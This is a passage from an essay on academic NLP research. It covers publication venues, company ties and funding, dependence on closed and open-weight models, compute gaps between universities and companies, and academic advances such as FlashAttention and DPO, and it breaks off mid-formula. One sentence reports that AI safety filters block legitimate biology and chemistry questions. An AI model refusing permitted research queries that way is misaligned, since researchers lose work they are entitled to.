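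Jurgens, of the University of Michigan, collected about 142,000 papers from 23 venues between 2010 and 2026 and used a language model to identify the NLP papers from their titles and abstracts. Jurgens then selected 4,181 established researchers who had published at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020, had worked mostly on NLP in those years, and had published on it again since. Until 2020, the average researcher in this group published 76 to 80 per cent of their papers at ACL venues, but by 2025 this had fallen to 63 per cent. The share at general machine learning venues such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML rose from about 4 per cent in 2015 to 31 per cent. Some of that gain came from AAAI and IJCAI, which cover all of AI and whose share dropped from 19 to 7 per cent.

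Academic researchers changed what they worked on between 2020 and 2022, at least three years after the Transformer paper. The timing matches the period when language models became large and general more closely than it matches the Transformer's introduction.

Part of the measured rise comes from labelling errors. When Jurgens checked a sample by hand, 21 per cent of the machine learning papers that the model had marked as NLP were about something else, such as general methods for making networks run faster. Removing that proportion of them would lower the 2025 share from 31 to about 26 per cent, but the increase would still be large.

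Much of the movement also took place within the ACL family. Since 2020, ACL conferences have published a second tier called Findings, for papers that reviewers consider sound but do not select for the main programme. Jurgens compared each author's papers from 2015–2020 with their papers from 2021–2026. The share in the main programmes of ACL conferences fell by 19.2 percentage points, while the share in Findings rose by 14.8 points and the share in general machine learning venues by 8.6. Because the number of papers had grown so quickly, many that might once have reached the main programme probably went to Findings.

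Growth could explain some of the rest. Between 2015 and 2025, yearly output rose about nine-fold at ACL venues, while the number of NLP papers at general machine learning conferences rose about twenty-fold. Jurgens compares each author's publications over time to rule out growth. This accounts for changes in who publishes, but an author who submits the same mix of papers to the same conferences every year will still get more of them accepted wherever the number of places grows fastest. Jurgens acknowledges that new machine learning venues increased the supply of places after 2022.

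The shift was about the same at every career stage, but the ACL share of the most-cited quarter of authors fell by 8.4 points less than that of the least-cited quarter.

Newcomers also shifted from ACL venues towards general machine learning venues. Jurgens studied 3,568 people who published their first NLP paper as first author between 2019 and 2024, and looked at where their first three such papers appeared. Among those who started in 2019, 84 per cent published most of the three at ACL venues, compared with 74 per cent of those who started in 2024. The share publishing mostly at general machine learning venues rose from 5 to 21 per cent. However, the later starters were counted only if they published three first-author papers within about two years, so they may not be typical.

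Supervisors could also explain where students publish. Among 1,228 people with a known doctoral start date, those whose supervisors published mostly at ACL venues were more likely to do so themselves, but the decline from year to year remained after Jurgens adjusted for this. The adjustment is limited because Jurgens could trace the supervisor's record for only 374 of the 1,228.

### New subjects or new habits?

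Authors could end up at machine learning conferences because they took up subjects that belong there, or because they sent the same kind of work to a different place. Jurgens separates the two with a method that economists use to study wage gaps. Let $w_t$ be the share of papers on topic $t$ and $s_t$ the share of those papers that appear at ACL venues. The change in the overall ACL share is then

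$$\Delta s=\underbrace{\sum_t \Delta w_t\, s_t}_{\text{new subjects}}+\underbrace{\sum_t w_t\, \Delta s_t}_{\text{new habits}}+\underbrace{\sum_t \Delta w_t\, \Delta s_t}_{\text{both together}}$$

where $w_t$ and $s_t$ without a Δ are the values from the earlier period.

Suppose researchers at first write 80 per cent of their papers on parsing and 20 per cent on making language models efficient. They publish 90 per cent of the parsing papers and 50 per cent of the efficiency papers at ACL venues, so the overall ACL share is 82 per cent. Later they split their papers evenly between the two subjects, and the ACL shares fall to 80 and 40 per cent, or 60 per cent overall. The change of subject accounts for 12 of the 22 points lost, because 30 per cent of the papers moved to a subject with an ACL share 40 points lower. The change of habit accounts for the other 10, because the ACL share fell by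 10 points within each subject. The third term is zero in this example.

Changes in where authors send work on the same subject account for 58 per cent of the gain at general machine learning conferences and nearly all of the loss at AAAI and IJCAI. The loss at ACL venues came from authors taking up new subjects. Within a given subject, they became slightly more likely to choose ACL.

Two features of the calculation weaken the result for ACL. It counts every paper equally, so the most prolific authors dominate, and on that basis ACL's share fell by only 1.4 points. The subject categories were also crude, with about 74 per cent of the papers in one called "Artificial Intelligence". A researcher who moved from parsing to prompting would usually stay in that category, so the method would record a change of habit. When Jurgens used 50 finer groups of papers instead, ACL's loss was again almost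 entirely due to new subjects, and the authors who had left ACL venues had changed subject noticeably more than those who stayed. Jurgens's opening summary, that habit matters more than topic, therefore holds for the gains of machine learning conferences but not for ACL's losses.

### The citation premium

Researchers may also have moved to machine learning conferences because papers there attract more citations. Jurgens matched each NLP paper at such a conference with the three ACL papers from the same year whose titles and abstracts were most similar. The machine learning papers typically had about 75 per cent more citations.

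The premium is not explained by well-known authors preferring machine learning conferences and bringing their readers with them. Jurgens took 4,015 people who had published at both machine learning and ACL venues and compared each person's machine learning papers with their most similar ACL papers. The premium was 118 per cent, larger than in the earlier comparison.

The comparison does not show that the choice of conference causes the difference in citations, and Jurgens does not claim that it does. Two papers with similar abstracts can differ greatly in quality. If researchers send their strongest work to ICLR and the rest to ACL venues, the same author's papers will show this gap, and it could well be larger within authors than between them. The ACL group also appears to include Findings and workshop papers, which would mean comparing machine learning papers that passed a demanding selection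 with some ACL papers that did not. Jurgens also did not ask any authors why they chose a venue. Settling the matter would require publishing the same paper in both places, which conferences do not allow.

The premium looks smaller when only main-programme papers are counted. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, collected 60,406 long papers from seven conferences between 2014 and 2024, leaving out Findings and workshops. The average ICLR paper had 230 citations and the average ACL paper 98, but the medians were 35 and 32, so ICLR's larger average comes mostly from a small number of very highly cited papers. The medians probably favour ACL slightly, because ICLR grew faster and its papers have had less time to collect citations. When Ma and colleagues counted only early citations, those received within one year, ICLR came first and ACL second, ahead of NeurIPS.

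## How far does academic NLP depend on companies?

In 2017, the year of the Transformer paper, about one paper in 20 in the ACL Anthology had an author at a large technology company. By 2022, one in seven did. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, calculated these figures from 78,187 papers going back to 1965.

Other counts are much higher. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found a company author on 27.65 per cent of 58,687 papers. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, found a company author on 44 of 100 papers sampled at random from the main programme of EMNLP 2022.

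| Study | Papers | Who counts as a company author | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and colleagues | ACL Anthology, 1965–2022 | Anyone at one of the 100 largest listed technology companies | 5% in 2017, 14% in 2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | ACL conferences, journals and workshops, 2000–2024 | Anyone at a for-profit company | 27.65% overall, 36% in 2022 |
| Aitken and colleagues | 100 papers from EMNLP 2022 | Anyone at a for-profit company | 44% |

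### Why the counts differ

The two studies probably differ mainly because they searched for different companies. Abdalla and colleagues searched for the 100 largest technology companies on a stock exchange list, so they missed OpenAI, Hugging Face and every other private firm. Bosten and Kleinberg searched for words such as "Ltd", "GmbH" and "Corporation", and for brand names, including OpenAI. Leaving out OpenAI can't explain much of the gap by itself, because OpenAI mostly publishes through its own channels instead of at conferences, as Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) point out in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. The many smaller firms outside the top 100 probably matter more.

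The share also depends on which venues and years are counted. Over the whole period that Bosten and Kleinberg studied, 35 per cent of EMNLP papers had a company author, compared with 32 per cent at ACL and 18 per cent at workshops. Aitken and colleagues sampled EMNLP, where companies are most common, while Abdalla and colleagues counted everything in the archive. Bosten and Kleinberg's average of 27.65 per cent includes many earlier years, when the share was below a quarter.

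All three studies count a paper as a company paper if at least one author works for a company. When Aitken and colleagues instead classified papers by where most authors worked, the company share fell from 44 per cent to 23. Most company papers also have authors from outside industry. Of the 16,226 that Bosten and Kleinberg found, only 1,574, or about one in ten, did not.

Abdalla and colleagues' own data suggest that their 14 per cent is too low for the main conferences. They picked one author at random from each ACL 2022 paper and looked up that person's CV. Of these 681 people, about 30 per cent worked for a company. Since most papers have several authors, the share of ACL 2022 papers with at least one company author was probably higher. About a third is therefore a reasonable estimate for ACL venues in the early 2020s, with a higher share at EMNLP and ACL and a lower one at workshops.

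Even this estimate leaves out much company research, because many papers that shaped the field appeared elsewhere. Jurgens lists several besides GPT-3, including a NeurIPS paper by Google researchers on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an ICLR paper by Microsoft researchers on LoRA, a way to fine-tune large models with fewer computing resources.

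Company authors do not necessarily run joint projects with universities. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found 1,919 joint papers among 20,549 at AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023. In about 80 per cent of them, the first author, who usually does most of the writing, came from a university. They also trained a program to tell the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers without company authors. Tested on equal numbers of each, it was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. They concluded that the content hardly differed.

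That is weak evidence against the idea that companies dictate what joint papers are about. An abstract may not mention which company's model or data the authors used, and both conferences cover all of AI. A first author with a university address may also have done the work as a company intern.

### Grants and internships

Companies also fund university researchers. Abdalla and colleagues found that 66 per cent of the faculty members whose CVs they could check had received company money, such as a grant or a research award. The figure was 72 per cent in the United States, 69 per cent in China and 38 per cent in Europe. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had given 18 per cent of the grants, more than any other company.

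These figures describe careers and are a poor measure of research budgets, because a small award from ten years earlier counts as much as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory. They also omit people who don't list their funding on their websites, who may have received more or less company money than the others.

Gnewuch and Ruas used a narrower measure, the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10 per cent of the papers, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51 per cent. NLP had the largest company share of the five fields they compared, at 11 per cent. For all ten conferences together, the company share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

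Acknowledgements understate company support because they need not name a company that pays an author's salary or once hired the author as an intern. But the wide gap between 10 and 51 per cent suggests that public and charitable money still paid for most of the funded research at these conferences.

Readers often cannot find out about an author's company ties. Bosten and Kleinberg note that ACL conferences do not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although academic journals do. They treat every company affiliation as a conflict, whether or not it affects an author's judgement, and suggest adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form.

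### From universities to companies

Students have closer ties to companies than their professors do. Among the student authors in Abdalla and colleagues' sample, 74 per cent had held a company scholarship or internship. Regions also differed less than they did among faculty, with 81 per cent in the United States, 75 per cent in China and 65 per cent in Europe. The smaller gap could mean that European researchers are becoming more willing to work with companies, but it may only reflect who attended one conference.

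Many students then take jobs in industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), citing Nur Ahmed and colleagues, reports that 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Established researchers also move. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study that traced careers through publication records and found that a quarter of the AI researchers at five top research institutions had moved to industry. Neither figure is for NLP alone. Since universities can't employ everyone they train, the second is a better measure of what academia loses.

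Of the 19 people Quanta Magazine interviewed for its history of the field, four worked at companies by 2025 and three more combined a company role with a post at a university or nonprofit institute. Sam Bowman had left New York University for Anthropic, and Tal Linzen worked for both New York University and Google. Linzen said it was confusing to pretend that a scientific conversation was going on when some participants had a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas had a student who considered dropping out because the important work seemed to be happening in industry. The student stayed, but Mooney thought the reasoning might be right.

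Money is one reason for the moves. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

### Models, datasets and scores to beat

A university group with no company authors or funding can still depend on companies for the models, data and results it uses in its research. Aitken and colleagues tried to measure this dependence. For each of their 100 papers, they recorded the pre-trained models, the datasets and the earlier scores that the researchers tried to beat. If a model had started from the weights of an older one, they followed the chain back to a model trained from scratch. They ignored citations of architectures, because anybody can use a design without paying for pre-training, so citations of the Transformer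 paper don't count towards their figures.

Of the 100 papers, 87 used a pre-trained model. The share was 86 per cent both for papers with only academic authors and for papers with a company author. Company papers more often introduced a new dataset or pre-trained model, while academic papers more often analysed an existing model or method, which takes less computing. Public code was available for 94 per cent of academic papers and 75 per cent of company papers.

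Aitken and colleagues then sorted the cited works by year of publication. Among those from 2022, companies had produced most of the models, datasets and scores to beat. Only 13.3 per cent of that year's papers in the Anthology had a company author, so the researchers concluded that the field relies on company work far more than that share would suggest.

The size of that gap is doubtful because the two shares were measured differently. The 13.3 per cent comes from Abdalla and colleagues' method, which covers only the 100 largest listed firms, while Aitken and colleagues counted a cited work as a company's if any of its authors worked at any for-profit firm. If 55 per cent of the cited works came from companies, that would be four times 13.3 per cent, but only one and a half times the 36 per cent that Bosten and Kleinberg found for 2022 with a broader definition. Many of the cited works were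 probably joint projects too. When Aitken and colleagues instead counted a work as a company's only if most of its authors worked at one, the pattern was the same but weaker.

Even so, the reliance on company models is hard to dispute, because almost nobody in the sample worked without a pre-trained model, and companies made most of the pre-trained models they used. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also concludes that NLP relies more than other AI subfields on large-scale pre-training led by industry.

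### Do companies make bigger advances?

The 100 papers contained 73 claims to have reached the best score so far, either overall or under some restriction, such as using only a few labelled examples. Academic and company papers made almost the same number of these claims. To compare how large the advances were, Aitken and colleagues calculated the relative gain for each score:

$$\text{relative gain}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{previous best}}{\text{previous best}}$$

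Aitken and colleagues averaged these gains over the metrics for each dataset, then over the datasets in each paper. On this measure, the average company paper improved on earlier results by more than twice as much as the average academic paper. When they counted the gain in points instead, the two groups' gains were nearly identical.

The two measures give different results because a relative gain depends on the starting score. Raising a score from 10 to 20 is a relative gain of 100 per cent, while raising it from 80 to 90 is a gain of 12.5 per cent, though both add ten points. Aitken and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer new tasks with low earlier scores, or be better at them, while academics stay with established benchmarks. Neither measure is neutral, since ten points may be harder to gain near the top of a scale.

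A few papers also strongly affect the averages. Aitken and colleagues left out three papers with relative gains above 2,000 per cent, but kept others with gains of 255, 148 and 108 per cent. Companies had seven of the ten largest gains and universities two. Under the majority rule, two of those seven company papers count as academic. The sample therefore can't show that companies make bigger advances.

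### Reliance or capture?

Aitken and colleagues use "capture" to mean companies using their influence to change the direction or findings of research. They write that their work "is not proof of industry capture". Proving capture would require showing that, without the companies, researchers would have asked different questions or discussed their results differently. They suggest comparing periods or subfields with more and less company involvement.

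Their figures are consistent with capture, but also with an ordinary division of labour, in which companies pay for expensive models and academics study them because they are free and good. A group that chooses BERT because it works best has a scientific reason, but Google's decisions still shape what the group studies. Companies can therefore influence academic research without intending to, which makes capture in the stricter sense hard to detect.

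### Which models do researchers use now?

Dependence on company models has grown since 2022. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list every model used in each of 74,029 Anthology papers from 2018 to June 2026. Of 425 entries checked by hand, 94.6 per cent were correct. The table gives the share of papers at the three main ACL conferences that used at least one model of each type, so a paper can appear in several columns. Closed models here are those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that are available only through the company's service.

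| Year | Closed models | Open-weight LLMs | BERT and similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 23% | 82% |
| 2024 | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| 2025 | 65% | 82% | 44% |
| 2026, to June | 65% | 88% | 31% |

The use of closed models nearly doubled in a year and then levelled off, while the use of open-weight models kept growing. Across all ACL venues since 2023, 47.8 per cent of papers used a closed model. OpenAI's models appeared in 95 per cent of those papers, which means many findings about "LLMs" are really findings about one company's products. About 56 per cent of American papers used closed models, compared with 25 per cent of French ones.

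Dong and colleagues did not record what each paper used its models for. A paper that used GPT-4 once to label some examples counts the same as one whose whole subject is GPT-4. Their figures therefore show how widely papers use these models, but not how many conclusions depend on them.

Open-weight models also come mostly from companies. Meta's appeared in 15,126 papers, followed by Alibaba's Qwen models, Mistral AI's, Google's and DeepSeek's. Once researchers download a model, its maker can't change or withdraw their copy. But the researchers still depend on a company for the next version, and they usually don't know what text the model was trained on.

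The companies that researchers depend on are changing. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched about 21 million papers from all the sciences and identified 157,446 since 2023 that had used a large language model in the research. To exclude papers that only mentioned a model, Dunivin trained a classifier on the text around the mentions. Among papers that used a single model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in the first half of 2026. By then Qwen had reached 22 per cent, and Meta's Llama had fallen to 8.6 per cent from a peak of 12 per cent the year before.

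In 2026, 44 per cent of the papers that used a single model family used open-weight models, most of them made by Chinese companies. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin found that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of others of choosing an open-weight model. Dunivin warns against reading the increase in open-weight use as a general commitment to open science, because price, quality, language and location may explain much of it. The figures cover every discipline, so they describe NLP only roughly, but they suggest that many researchers have switched from one company's models to another's.

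### What can an experiment on a closed model show?

Arguments about closed models began with GPT-3, when Anna Rogers compared testing it to unpaid product testing and others replied that science had to study the best systems. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more precise question of what conclusions experiments on closed models can support, and identifies several obstacles to reliable inference.

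A company may update a model without changing its name, so researchers who repeat a test later may be testing a different system. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 per cent between March and June 2023. Both GPT-3.5 versions in that study have since become unavailable.

The service around a closed model may also add hidden instructions to the user's question, search the web, use a calculator or filter the answer. If a chatbot does well at arithmetic, outsiders can't tell whether the network learned to calculate or the service used a calculator. Comparing two such products therefore can't show which training method or network design is better.

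Closed services usually return only text, but many experiments, such as the 2018 test of German verb agreement, need the probabilities a model gives to particular words. OpenAI's original GPT-3 service made such tests possible, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that gives the probability of a word the researcher chooses. Researchers can ask a chatbot which of two sentences is grammatical, but this tests how well it answers questions about grammar, and it favours larger models with more instruction training.

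Private training data is a further problem. If a benchmark's questions were in the training text, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Most makers of open-weight models also keep their data private, so researchers can check for this only in fully open models, such as OLMo, which release their training data.

### The case for studying the frontier

Despite these objections, closed models can support some claims. If a closed model solves a problem, that proves a machine can solve it, whatever the hidden parts were. If the answer is a mathematical proof, anyone can check it without access to the model. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in research on how people use AI products and what harm the products do, since such research should study the products people use.

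They argue that a closed model's higher reported score is not reason enough to choose it, because the score is hard to trust. Dong and colleagues are more sympathetic to using the newest models, which they call legitimate and often necessary, especially when the model is the object of study. They think the problem comes later, when the company withdraws the model and the published claim remains.

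Whether researchers should use closed company models depends on what they use them for. A researcher who asks what the best systems can do has to test those systems, and most of them are closed. Sorting 10,000 film reviews usually doesn't require the best system, and an open-weight model would make the work easier to repeat. Most disagreement should therefore be about papers that draw general conclusions about language models from one company's product.

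Many experiments on closed models can no longer be repeated. Dong and colleagues checked the models used in each paper against the companies' published retirement dates. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model, 71.6 per cent used at least one that the company had since withdrawn or planned to withdraw, and 34.3 per cent used at least one that was already shut down. In 1,348 papers, none of the closed models used was still available.

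These numbers are approximate, since only 14 per cent of mentions gave the exact version. When a paper gave only the name "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the retirement date for the whole line, so they may have counted some models as withdrawn too early. They left out names as vague as "ChatGPT", so their count probably misses many more withdrawn models. They also cite a study of 85 software engineering papers that relied on OpenAI models, in which the reviewers could not fully reproduce any of the papers.

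Governments can cut off access too. Dong and colleagues mention that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. They also point out that safety filters can block legitimate questions in biology and chemistry.

Rules for authors and reviewers have changed little. Michaelov and colleagues found only one research venue with a policy on closed models. ACL Rolling Review, the ACL's shared reviewing system, says reviewers should not ask authors to compare their work with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues would also let reviewers reject a paper that draws conclusions from a closed model without justifying its use. Dong and colleagues want authors to report the model's exact version, the access route, the cost and a plan for when the model disappears. They would not make omitting them grounds for rejection, because they fear that strict rules would penalise groups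 with little money.

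## Can universities still do leading work?

Academics rely on company models largely because they can't afford to train comparable ones. Training the base Transformer in 2017 took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training GPT-3 three years later took 3.14 × 10²³, about 95,000 times as many. The eight-GPU machine that trained the base Transformer in 12 hours would have needed 130 years to train GPT-3.

That ratio makes growth across the field look faster than it was, because the base Transformer took little compute to train even by 2017 standards. The most compute-intensive system that Vaswani and colleagues listed for comparison, a Facebook ensemble, used 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, and GPT-3 took only about 260 times as many. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) puts the doubling time for the training compute of notable AI models at roughly five months, or about a five-fold rise each year.

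Companies seldom publish these figures for current models, but Anthropic did so in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer, who also worked on the 2020 scaling study, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a limit about 320 times GPT-3's total. If training runs had doubled every five months since GPT-3, they would have reached roughly 10²⁸ by now. Part of the gap arises because GPT-3 was unusually large for its date, but at least one leading company seems to have grown its runs much more slowly than the trend.

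Anthropic said that it trained most of its Claude models in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Its largest models may have used more, as a reader pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Other companies may have too. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thought that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals.

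Universities can't take much comfort from this, because a successful training run is only part of the computing a company pays for. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against 433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money goes on serving customers, but the three-month total is still over six times what the US government allocated to non-defence academic AI research for all of 2021.

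*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* attributes nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024 to industry and none to universities. "Notable" is a looser category than "largest", and a model can qualify by being widely used, which favours companies that can build it into their products. The academic count also excludes joint projects. Neither point changes the picture much, because the academic count is zero.

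### What can an academic group train?

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports that 57.4 per cent of the NLP researchers surveyed had been unable to run some experiments because they lacked computing power. It also reports that 87.8 per cent of the participants, who included company researchers, had access to only 9.7 per cent of the GPUs.

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what computing hardware they could use for a single experiment. Typically, they could use four GPUs for a few days. Some could have four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Eighty-five per cent had no budget for renting machines, and 41 per cent could not spread one job over several machines. The respondents were recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so they may not be typical, but later evidence from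 published papers agrees with their answers.

The group then measured how long such hardware would take to pre-train existing models. Its main example was Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, which had originally taken 64 GPUs three days. With standard settings, four A100s, a type of GPU common in universities, would need 41 days. Khandelwal and colleagues tried nearly 3,000 configurations to find a faster one. They used faster code for the attention step and saved memory, for instance by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them. Recalculating takes time, but the freed memory allows more examples to be processed at once, which can make training faster overall. The best configuration needed 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 for the original training.

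The table gives their best times in days. The H100 is a newer and faster GPU. RoBERTa is a version of BERT that Facebook retrained on more text in 2019.

| Model | Weights | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 4 H100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 31 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 69 | 32 |
| RoBERTa | 350 million | 100 | 50 | 44 | 23 |

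These figures are optimistic for a research project, because Khandelwal and colleagues extrapolated from a few timed training steps and left out the failed and repeated runs that a new idea usually needs. Still, a billion-weight model is within reach of a well-equipped group, and a machine with four A100s cost about 85,000 dollars in 2024. But only 17 per cent of the respondents reported pre-training models with fewer than a billion weights. Most used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run existing ones and train small ones.

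At full speed, four A100 GPUs can do 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in 18 days, enough to train the base Transformer almost 600 times. Training GPT-3 on the same GPUs would take eight years, and training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations would take about 2,500 years.

Falling costs have made older models easier to reproduce. In July 2024 the engineer Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, in 24 hours on one rented eight-GPU machine for 672 dollars. But the computing power behind leading models has grown faster than academic hardware. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected the GPU details reported in 13,921 papers at the three main ACL conferences. The median set-up's speed rose 14-fold, from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, almost exactly that of four A100s. Compute that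 doubles every five months grows about 4,000-fold in the same time.

### Do papers need big machines?

Chen and colleagues also found a surprisingly weak link between computing power and recognition. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of all reported GPU capacity, but received only 27 to 32 per cent of citations and 20 to 33 per cent of awards. Of these papers, 14.5 per cent were in the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others. After adjustment for year, venue and topic, ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 places on a 100-place citation ranking.

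The hardware figures are very incomplete. Only 38.5 per cent of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs. A group that fine-tunes a Qwen model on four GPUs reports those four, not the thousands Alibaba used to train it, and a group that pays for a closed model may report none. The companies' largest projects mostly appear outside ACL venues or not at all. So a university group can write a well-cited ACL paper with modest equipment if someone else has trained the model.

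Outside the ACL, the link between computing power and citations may be stronger. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found only a modest connection between citations and the number of GPUs, but a stronger one with their combined speed. Companies dominated the research using the most computing power.

Chen and colleagues found that work on agents, code and language modelling used the most powerful hardware, while work on syntax, sentiment and discourse used much less. Limited equipment may therefore steer academics towards certain questions without making their papers on those questions any worse.

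### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Academics who can't train a leading model can still download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

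Other estimates range from four to ten months. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index. For cybersecurity, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. If so, Raschka's estimate of three months is probably too short. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

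Despite the short delay, these models are hard to use. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up about 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each, while four 80-gigabyte A100s hold 320 gigabytes. The typical group in the 2024 survey could not load the model, let alone fine-tune it, and would have to use a smaller one.

Downloadable weights do not show how a model came to be the way it is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Pythia, OLMo, Marin and Hugging Face's SmolLM as the main fully open exceptions.

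EleutherAI, a nonprofit that began as a group of volunteers, released Pythia in 2023. It consists of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained them on the same texts in the same order and saved 154 snapshots of each during training. A researcher can therefore look up when a fact first appeared in a model's training and find the first snapshot that can repeat it. No company's leading model allows this. OLMo offers similar access with newer and stronger models.

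Apertus, released in 2025, most clearly shows what universities can do with public money. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained its larger version, with 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* formula, this took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 20 times as many as GPT-3 took about five years earlier and a sixteenth of 10²⁶.

They could do so because Switzerland pooled its hardware. In 2024 a Swiss respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that a national programme would soon provide GPUs for all the country's universities, and the group established that there would be 10,000. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, these could in theory do GPT-3's training in nine hours and 10²⁶ operations, the scale of Anthropic's 2026 releases, in 116 days. Training in practice reaches perhaps a third of that speed, so one model of that size could occupy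 all 10,000 GPUs for a year.

In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began piloting a national AI research resource, which gives academics time on government and company computers. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report on the plan, argued that few researchers need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, while many need four to eight they can use interactively. Giving many researchers small allocations suits most research, but it won't produce a leading model. Access is also uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the most research-intensive universities supplied 71 per cent of the users of national computing systems between 2014 and 2023, and used about three quarters of the computing time.

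### Four university projects that companies adopted

Universities can still do leading work without training the strongest model. Academics, usually using a handful of GPUs, have changed how companies train, adjust, run and test their models.

FlashAttention makes attention faster without changing its result. Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo published it in 2022. They started from the fact that chips calculate quickly but move data slowly, which Noam Shazeer had stressed as a problem for recurrent networks. A GPU has a large memory and a tiny on-chip memory that is about 12 times faster. Ordinary attention code writes the whole table of scores to the large memory and reads it back for the softmax. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the table holds 100 million scores per head. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory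 and keeps only running totals.

The "River banks flood" example shows why this gives the same answer. After "River" and "banks", the exponentials add up to 3.03, and the values multiplied by their exponentials add up to (20.3, 10). "Flood" adds 2.03 to the first total and (10.1, 10.1) to the second. Dividing (30.4, 20.1) by 5.06 gives (6.0, 4.0), as before, and the program never had to store all the scores at once.

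With FlashAttention, Dao's group trained the smallest GPT-2 on one eight-GPU machine in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using Hugging Face's code. That is about 22 GPU-days, which many universities can afford. PyTorch built the method into its standard attention function in 2023, so people who train Transformers often use it without choosing to. Khandelwal and colleagues relied on FlashAttention for their own speed-ups. Dao later co-designed Mamba, a state-space model that does not use attention.

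Direct preference optimisation (DPO) simplifies the second stage of instruction training, the one based on people's rankings. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed in 2023 that the separate network that learns to predict those rankings is unnecessary. For each pair of ranked answers, DPO adjusts the model directly to reduce

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\Big)$$

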